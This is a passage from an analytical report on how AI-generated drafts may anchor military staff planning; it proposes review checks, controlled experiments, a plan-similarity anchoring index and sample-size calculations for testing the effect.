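A model can supply some of the counterarguments. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) describes an assistant that showed users a case for a different answer when their trust in it was high. These users followed wrong advice 42.4 percent of the time, compared with 56.4 percent when they weren't shown the other case. Generating counterarguments this way saves planners work, but it can't bring up a consideration the model has missed.

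### Warnings and rewards

General warnings help much less. Mussweiler and colleagues describe experiments by Wilson and co-workers in which people stayed anchored even after a warning explained the direction of the bias. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) concludes that warnings about AI change awareness more readily than behavior. An "AI can make mistakes" banner is therefore unlikely to protect a staff. Naming a specific defect can help, as it did in the design experiments.

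Rewards have mixed effects. A prize for the best estimate did not reduce anchoring in the work by Wilson's group, and a bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no meaningful difference in the emissions task. But *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) found that money and the difficulty of checking the AI's answer both affected how much people overrelied on it.

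Motivation can help only if effort can improve the answer. An engineer with a reason to be careful can recalculate a draft's travel times, but even a careful planner can't know for certain where the enemy will move its reserve. This doesn't explain every failure, because the emissions figures could be checked. The bonus in that experiment was only 75 pence, and people may already have been trying their best.

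Making claims easier to check may work better than urging people to check them. For example, a draft could show its fuel calculation line by line so that the logistics officer can test each figure. A longer explanation isn't enough by itself. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment with 308 people in which explanations increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, while citing sources reduced reliance on incorrect ones.

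### Four checks a staff could use

The table applies this research to a draft that sends armor over the northern bridge. The times are rough estimates, and none of the experiments cited in the table used military planners.

| Check | Problem it targets | Cost in time | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the recommendation and show only the evidence | Fixation on the draft's concept | 30 minutes to prepare, plus time to develop a COA | Studies of explanations without recommendations |
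| Require a written reason the draft would fail | Anchoring and automation bias | 10 minutes per section, plus checking | Car experts listing arguments against a price |
| Require one COA that breaks the main assumption | Fixation and shared false assumptions | One to two hours for a sketch | Chess players after the familiar win was removed |
| Show several drafts at once in random order | Anchoring on the first draft | 20 minutes to read each draft | Online participants who saw inconsistent explanations |

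To withhold the recommendation, one officer copies the draft's information on roads, enemy positions and crossing sites onto a separate page and leaves out the proposed attack. That officer shouldn't help develop the COAs because they have seen the proposal. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* suggests that people high in need for cognition benefit most from information without a recommendation. The meal experiment doesn't test this check because its forcing functions delayed both the explanation and the suggestion.

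Evidence gathered to justify a northern attack may still lead planners to choose that attack. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) criticizes existing forcing functions for explaining only the machine's decision. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes an alternative called evaluative AI, which gives evidence for and against each option without recommending one. The officer could ask for this evidence on each crossing the staff has thought of, such as the northern bridge, the southern ford and a floating bridge.

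A written reason for failure should name a place, unit or time that somebody can check. Engineers and intelligence officers can investigate "The enemy destroys the northern bridge before the second company crosses", but "the enemy may react" is too vague. Each section should write its reason before the group discusses the draft, so that the sections don't all repeat one officer's objection. Planners may accept this step readily, since the brigade staff readily accepted a similar exercise when it tried the Recognitional Planning Model.

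To break the main assumption, the commander declares the northern bridge destroyed and asks for a COA that doesn't use it, much as the chess researchers changed the position so that the smothered mate no longer worked. This check takes longer than the others, but it gives the commander an alternative. It works only if the staff chooses the right assumption, so planners should also examine the slide of facts, where the assumption about the bridge may have been listed as a fact.

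Showing planners several drafts at once prevents any single one from getting all the early attention. If three planners each receive three drafts in an independent random order, there is still a one-in-nine chance that all three read the same draft first. Giving each planner a different draft to read first avoids this. The drafts should also have different main efforts.

The evidence for this check is indirect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people relied less on incorrect answers when the explanations contained inconsistencies, but they weren't comparing separate drafts. Conflicting plans might similarly prompt a staff to investigate, but they might also use up its time or make it harder to think of a fourth option.

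A staff with 15 minutes should probably list reasons the draft would fail. With two hours, it would do better to develop a course of action that doesn't rely on the draft's main assumption, because objections alone don't give the commander another plan.

### How checks become box-ticking

A check takes time on every plan but may find a serious problem in only a few, so planners have a reason to rush it. *Who Does What?* reports that some studies found forcing functions could worsen automation bias, and mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians. A completed form may also give a commander false confidence that someone examined the draft. Planners could have the model write the required objection and paste it in without thinking about it.

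The staff's records can help show whether the checks have become a formality. The same objection, such as "weather may delay the crossing", may appear in plan after plan. Timestamps may show that planners wrote their reasons in seconds or after the commander had chosen. If 20 checks lead to no changes, questions or calculations, they are probably a formality, although 20 good drafts could produce the same record. Beck and colleagues suggest monitoring for reviewers who consistently accept or reject every AI suggestion.

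A planted error gives more direct evidence. During a training exercise, an instructor could add a pause to the draft plan that leaves the armor within range of enemy artillery, then count how many sections notice it. Suppose eight of ten find the flaw when the check is new, but only three of ten find a similarly difficult one six months later. The check has probably become less effective, even if every section still completes the form. Finding the flaw should require tactical understanding, because a staff could keep catching typing errors after it has stopped questioning the plan. The instructor should reveal the error afterward so that it doesn't end up in a real order.

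## How to measure anchoring of plans on AI drafts

To measure whether AI drafts anchor plans, a researcher has to compare the plans of many staffs that differ only in the draft they received. No military exercise from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this. An instructor can plant an error in a draft, but that only tests whether one staff catches it.

### Why existing exercises can't answer the question

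Most of these exercises had no comparison group, and those that did were not testing the effect of an AI draft. In November 2025, two groups of 16 students at the Army's Command and General Staff College used a language model to referee a war game. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* reports that they played nine turns in under three hours, while parallel teams without AI completed one or two each. The groups with AI also found 40 percent more risks and branches. But a group that plays more turns has more chances to find risks, and the write-up, by instructors and students at the college, does not mention random assignment or blind scoring. The students had also developed their COAs before the model refereed them, so the exercise can't show whether a model's draft would have changed those COAs.

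In another war game at the college, the staff changed its mind after seeing the model's answer, and there is no way to tell whether it should have. Small Wars Journal's *Accelerating Decision-Making* (2026) describes a turn in which three friendly companies had to hold more than five enemy companies in place. In the model's result, the friendly force kept 75 percent of its combat power and the enemy kept 40 percent, which the staff thought was too optimistic. The model's explanation was air and artillery support. When the staff reran the turn with weaker support, friendly strength fell to between 55 and 70 percent, and the article concludes that the model's logic had been sound.

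However, the reruns came from the same model, so they show only that its answers vary sensibly with its inputs. The staff may have corrected a false assumption about its own firepower, or it may have accepted a bad number because it came with a fluent explanation. A second staff whose model had first answered 55 percent would have helped distinguish these possibilities. If both staffs had defended the figure they saw first, anchoring would be the more likely explanation.

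Self-reports can also be skewed by who keeps using an AI model. At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, students who kept using the model in the later planning steps reported better answers from it. Chapa and Cantu suggest that this self-selected group got better results by persisting. But students who got poor answers may have stopped using the model, and the surveys can't show which explanation is right.

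Units also choose where to use AI. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that one Army unit chose not to use it for COA development during an April training rotation in Louisiana, because its leaders thought language models don't understand three-dimensional space. Comparing that unit's plans with those of a unit that used AI drafts would mix the effect of the drafts with differences in commanders, staffs and missions.

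Even with a proper control group, a study that uses only one draft can't distinguish anchoring from useful advice. Suppose staffs that read a draft proposing an attack in the north choose to attack there more often than staffs that read no draft. The draft may have anchored them, or it may have helped them see that the north is the best place to attack.

### What CAE's experiment measured

*Evaluating an LLM-based Course-of-Action-Analysis assistant for simulated tactical decision-making* (Price, Coutino and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the few controlled experiments on people using a language model to help with courses of action. The simulation company CAE asked ten of its employees, none with military experience, to protect a site in a computer simulation using a drone, a patrol boat, a security guard, an armed unit and an emergency vehicle. Each participant played four ten-minute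 rounds, with and without the assistant, facing either 5 or 14 threats. The order of the rounds varied between participants, so practice shouldn't explain the differences between them.

The assistant consisted of three OpenAI models. At the start, one wrote a complete COA that the participants never saw. Another turned that COA into a suggested next step, such as sending a guard to help a lost civilian. The third answered questions.

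Price and colleagues measured how many threats participants investigated and resolved, how quickly they did so, where they looked, and how they rated their workload, the system's usability and their trust in it. When there were 14 threats, participants investigated 67 percent of them with the assistant and 84 percent without it, but resolved about the same share either way. They spent about a fifth of their time looking at the assistant, which left less time to watch the site. The researchers think this distraction explains why participants investigated fewer threats.

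Some of the published statistics are inconsistent. For example, one test result of 0.37 is incompatible with the very low probability printed beside it. The direct comparison of investigated threats doesn't have this problem, but a sample of ten people is very small.

None of these measures can detect anchoring, because a participant who followed every suggestion could have resolved as many threats as one who ignored them all. The researchers logged both the suggestions and the participants' actions, so they could have counted how often participants sent the unit the assistant named. But participants without the assistant would often have sent the same unit, because a guard is the obvious choice for a lost civilian. To measure the assistant's influence, the researchers would have had to vary its suggestions while keeping the threat the same.

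Other work tests only the model, not the people using it. For example, an Army War College experiment found that language models lack reliable long-term memory, according to Military Strategy Magazine. This finding helps predict what will be wrong with a draft, but not whether a staff will copy the draft.

### Four experiments

The table describes four experiments that would separate the possible effects of a draft. Each experiment randomly assigns teams to different versions and gives every team the same order, maps, intelligence reports and total time.

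| Experiment | What the teams receive | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Two drafts | Draft A, an equally good but different draft B, or no draft | How much the plan depends on which draft the team happened to read |
| Two labels | One draft, presented as the work of an AI or of a human planner | The effect of the supposed author |
| Planted flaw | A sound draft, the same draft with one serious flaw, or no draft | Whether teams copy a mistake that their own documents contradict |
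| Before or after | One draft, before or after the team writes its own COAs | The effect of the order |

The two-draft experiment is the most important because two different plans can't both be the right answer. For the river crossing, draft A could send the armor over the northern bridge and draft B over the southern ford. If teams with draft A tend to go north and teams with draft B tend to go south, the difference must come from the drafts. Before the experiment, officers who won't take part should war-game both drafts and revise them until neither is clearly better. The drafts should also be equally long and polished.

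The teams that get no draft show how staffs plan on their own. Without those teams, a researcher could learn that the two drafts led to different plans, but not whether either draft reduced the number of options teams considered.

The label experiment has a precedent from before language models. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes tests of CADET, a program that turned a planner's rough COA into a detailed schedule of who does what and when. Nine Army and Marine officers graded schedules by CADET and by human staffs without knowing which was which. The researchers also made a disguised copy of each schedule, cleaning up spelling and terminology in the human ones to make them look machine-made and adding spelling errors and inconsistencies to CADET's.

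The researchers found no bias against schedules that looked computer-made. On a ten-point scale, the human schedules averaged 3.9 in their original style and 4.4 when both styles were combined, so the cleaned-up copies must have averaged close to 5. With so few grades, the difference could easily be chance, but graders may also prefer tidy work. A label experiment on AI drafts should therefore change only the line that names the author. Whoever runs it would have to tell the officers about the deception afterward.

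In the planted-flaw experiment, the documents must contain evidence that reveals the flaw. If the draft sends all the fuel over one road, for example, an engineer's annex should state that the road can't carry it. Otherwise a team could find the flaw only by guessing. Researchers also need the teams without a draft as a comparison, because some of them will make the same mistake unprompted. Recordings of the discussion would show which teams never noticed the problem and which noticed it but kept the plan anyway, as the War College team did for a time.

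The before-or-after experiment tests human-first sequencing on actual plans. Total time has to be equal for all teams, or those that write their own COAs first may do better only because they worked longer. These teams also leave a record of their first plan, so researchers can see how far each team moved toward the AI draft.

### What to record

For each final plan, two coders who don't know which draft the team saw should record the main effort, the axis of attack, the form of maneuver, the reserve and the phasing. Researchers must write the coding rules before the first team starts, because deciding afterward whether "north" includes the upstream ferry, for example, could let them get the result they want.

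Officers who don't know which group each team was in should also count the team's distinguishable COAs. They should see the COAs without names or slogans, because names like Iron Hammer and Swift Current make similar plans sound different. Software that scores diversity could help sort the COAs, but it may not distinguish a plan that goes north from one that goes south.

Whether the team found the planted flaw needs its own record, with the time and what the team did about it.

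Other officers should then score the quality of the plans, ideally after war-gaming them against a live opponent. They shouldn't see the drafts or the coders' results. Coding and quality scoring should be kept apart because the same features can affect both. Marine Corps University's *5-13 Pos Eval Criteria* lists phasing and the weighting of the main effort among the criteria a commander may use to judge COAs. An officer who has just read a well-phased draft might reward plans for resembling it.

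The CADET tests measured only the quality of plans. The researchers ran the grading experiment partly to answer planners who worried that the enemy could predict a computer's plans. But the officers graded correctness, completeness and how each plan compared with typical Army work, so ten nearly identical plans could have earned high grades on all three.

### An index for plans

The numerical anchoring index compares the gap between two groups' estimates with the gap between their anchors. Plans can't be subtracted from one another, but researchers can measure how similar they are, so the index below adapts the numerical one to use similarity. This adaptation is new, and nobody has tested it on real plans.

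Let s be the similarity of two plans, from 0 to 1. The simplest way to measure s is the share of the five coded features that match. The table compares two drafts with one team's plan.

| Feature | Draft A | Draft B | The team's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main effort | Armored brigade | Armored brigade | Armored brigade |
| Axis | North | South | North |
| Form of maneuver | Envelopment | Frontal attack | Frontal attack |
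| Reserve | Tank battalion | Helicopter infantry | Tank battalion |
| Phasing | Three phases | Three phases | Two phases |

The drafts match on two of five features, so s(A,B) = 0.4. The team's plan matches draft A on three features and draft B on two, so its similarities are 0.6 and 0.4. Subtracting one from the other shows which draft the plan is closer to:

D = s(plan, A) − s(plan, B)

Here D = 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so this plan leans slightly toward draft A. The index compares the average D of the teams that read each draft:

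plan index = (mean D of teams given A − mean D of teams given B) ÷ [2 × (1 − s(A,B))]

Suppose D averages 0.25 among teams that read draft A and −0.11 among teams that read draft B. The index is (0.25 + 0.11) ÷ (2 × 0.6) = 0.36 ÷ 1.2 = 0.30.

An index of 0 means that, on average, the plans leaned the same way whichever draft the teams had read. The index is 1 if every team copied all the features on which the drafts differ, because D would then be 0.6 for teams with draft A and −0.6 for teams with draft B. A negative index means that teams moved away from the draft they read, perhaps because they distrusted it.

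The teams without a draft provide a baseline for measuring how much each draft shifted the plans. If their D averages 0.07, each draft shifted its readers' average by 0.18. If it averages 0.25, draft A made no difference on average, and draft B accounts for the whole gap between the two groups that had drafts. That could happen if most staffs would have attacked in the north anyway.

The index can't detect the influence of anything the two drafts share. Both drafts in the table have three phases, so a team that copies the phasing makes its plan more similar to both by the same amount, and D stays the same. If both drafts assumed that a bridge would survive, every team could adopt the assumption without changing the index. To detect this influence, researchers have to compare how often the shared feature appears in plans by teams with and without a draft.

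The index alone can't show whether a draft harmed planning. If two drafts are equally good, a team that adopts whichever one it receives will have a high index but may lose nothing and save half a day. It may also have missed a third plan better than both, and the index would be the same. Even when the index is low, a draft might have cut the number of serious COAs from three to one without changing the final choice. Researchers need the quality scores and the count of COAs to tell these cases apart.

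### How many teams it takes

A team that produces one plan counts as one data point, however many officers it has. Its members hear the same arguments and settle on the same axis, so counting 16 officers as 16 independent results would make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

The number of teams depends on the standardized effect, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation between teams. For the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, meaning a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect that exists, the approximate formula is

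teams per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect² ≈ 15.7 ÷ effect²

Detecting an effect of 0.5 requires about 63 teams per group, and detecting an effect of 0.8 requires about 25. Correcting for sample size raises these to 64 and 26. In the example, if D has a standard deviation of 0.45 between teams, the difference of 0.36 is an effect of 0.8. Under the same assumption, an index of about 0.19 would be an effect of 0.5.

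If a third group of teams plans without a draft, the experiment needs 192 teams to detect an effect of 0.5, or 78 to detect an effect of 0.8. At five officers per team, that is 960 or 390 officers.

The planted-flaw experiment has a yes-or-no outcome, so it needs its own sample-size calculation. If 20 percent of teams without a draft would make the mistake and 50 percent of teams with the flawed draft would, about 39 teams per group are enough. Testing whether an AI label increases anchoring takes far more teams than testing whether a draft causes any anchoring, because researchers would have to run the two-draft experiment under both labels and compare the two results, each based on only half the teams.

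Existing experiments are far smaller than this. In a second CADET test, *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* compared one team of eight officers who used the program with one team that planned by hand. The researchers saw no sign that the program encouraged planning by the book. But with only one team on each side, nobody can separate the program's effect from ordinary differences between teams.

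### What a smaller experiment can do

A staff college could start by testing officers individually. Each officer would read draft A, draft B or no draft, then sketch a one-page COA without talking to anyone. Because the unit of analysis is the officer, 128 officers are enough to detect an effect size of 0.5 between draft A and draft B. This design leaves out staff discussion, where a logistics officer might overturn the draft, so the result would apply to individual planners and might overstate the effect on a staff.

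Testing each team twice also reduces the number of teams needed. A team could plan one operation with draft A and a different operation with draft B, in random order. Even if a team's results on the two operations are unrelated, about 65 teams tested twice can replace 128 tested once. Even fewer are needed for outcomes on which some teams are consistently better, such as the number of COAs. If those results have a correlation of 0.5 between operations, about 34 teams are enough to compare planning with and without a draft. However, a team that has discovered one planted flaw will look for another, so the planted-flaw experiment can use each team only once.

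A college that can manage only eight teams per group should still run the experiment, provided it doesn't overinterpret the result. The experiment would have roughly a 30 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.8, so a nonsignificant result would be very weak evidence that drafts are harmless. Several colleges could use the same scenario, drafts and coding rules and combine their results, as long as students don't pass the scenario on to the next class.

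### When raters disagree

Officers often disagree about what makes a plan good. In the CADET grading, the standard deviations were between 1.6 and 2.4 points on the ten-point scale, and comments on the same schedule differed sharply.

Disagreement among graders can hide a real difference in quality. CADET's schedules averaged 4.2 and the human ones 4.4, and the researchers concluded that the program saved time without any loss of quality. But nine officers graded only four schedules each, for a total of 36 grades. If half of those grades went to CADET's schedules and half to the human ones, the margin of error on the difference is about 1.3 points, so either set could have been a full point better.

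Disagreement between raters can greatly increase the number of teams an experiment needs. If a draft changes the true quality of plans by 0.8 standard deviations, and two officers' scores for the same plans have a correlation of only 0.4, using one rater per plan shrinks the measured effect to 0.8 × √0.4, or about 0.5. The experiment then needs over 60 teams per group, when 26 would have been enough with perfect scores. Averaging the scores of four independent raters reduces this to about 35 per group. It is usually easier to find three more raters than 50 more teams across the two groups.

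Blinding can also fail. Some officers disliked CADET's unusually detailed schedules and apparently assumed that human staffs had wasted time on them. They guessed wrong about the author, but the detail still affected their grades. A clerk could reduce this problem by rewriting every plan in the same format and at the same length, without fixing its flaws.

Raters should disagree less about coded features than about plan quality, because whether the armor crosses in the north is mostly a matter of fact. Researchers may be tempted to report only the plan index because it is easier to measure.

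### Why the results won't identify susceptible officers

Research on numerical anchoring suggests that such an experiment would be a poor way for a commander to decide which officers to keep away from the drafts because they are easily anchored. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* pooled 41 studies with 9,825 people who had each answered several anchoring questions. A person's score on one question barely predicted their score on another, with an average correlation of about 0.13. At that correlation, each officer would need to work through about 16 problems for the combined score to reach the usual minimum for reliability.

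This is consistent with the large average effect of anchors. If an anchor moves nearly everyone by a similar amount, the groups differ clearly, but individuals differ little in how far they move.

Weight-of-advice scores are more reliable, but they measure which of two anchors a person prefers, the estimate they have already written down or the adviser's. An officer with a low score may therefore be stubborn rather than resistant to anchoring.

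In most of the few studies with reliable anchoring scores, the scores largely reflected whether people tended to give high or low numbers. Planners' scores could have the same problem, since an officer who always favors a bold envelopment will look anchored when the draft proposes one and independent when it doesn't. Giving every officer both kinds of draft would help separate this preference from anchoring. The pooled studies had no data on experts, so experienced planners may differ from one another more consistently than these participants did.
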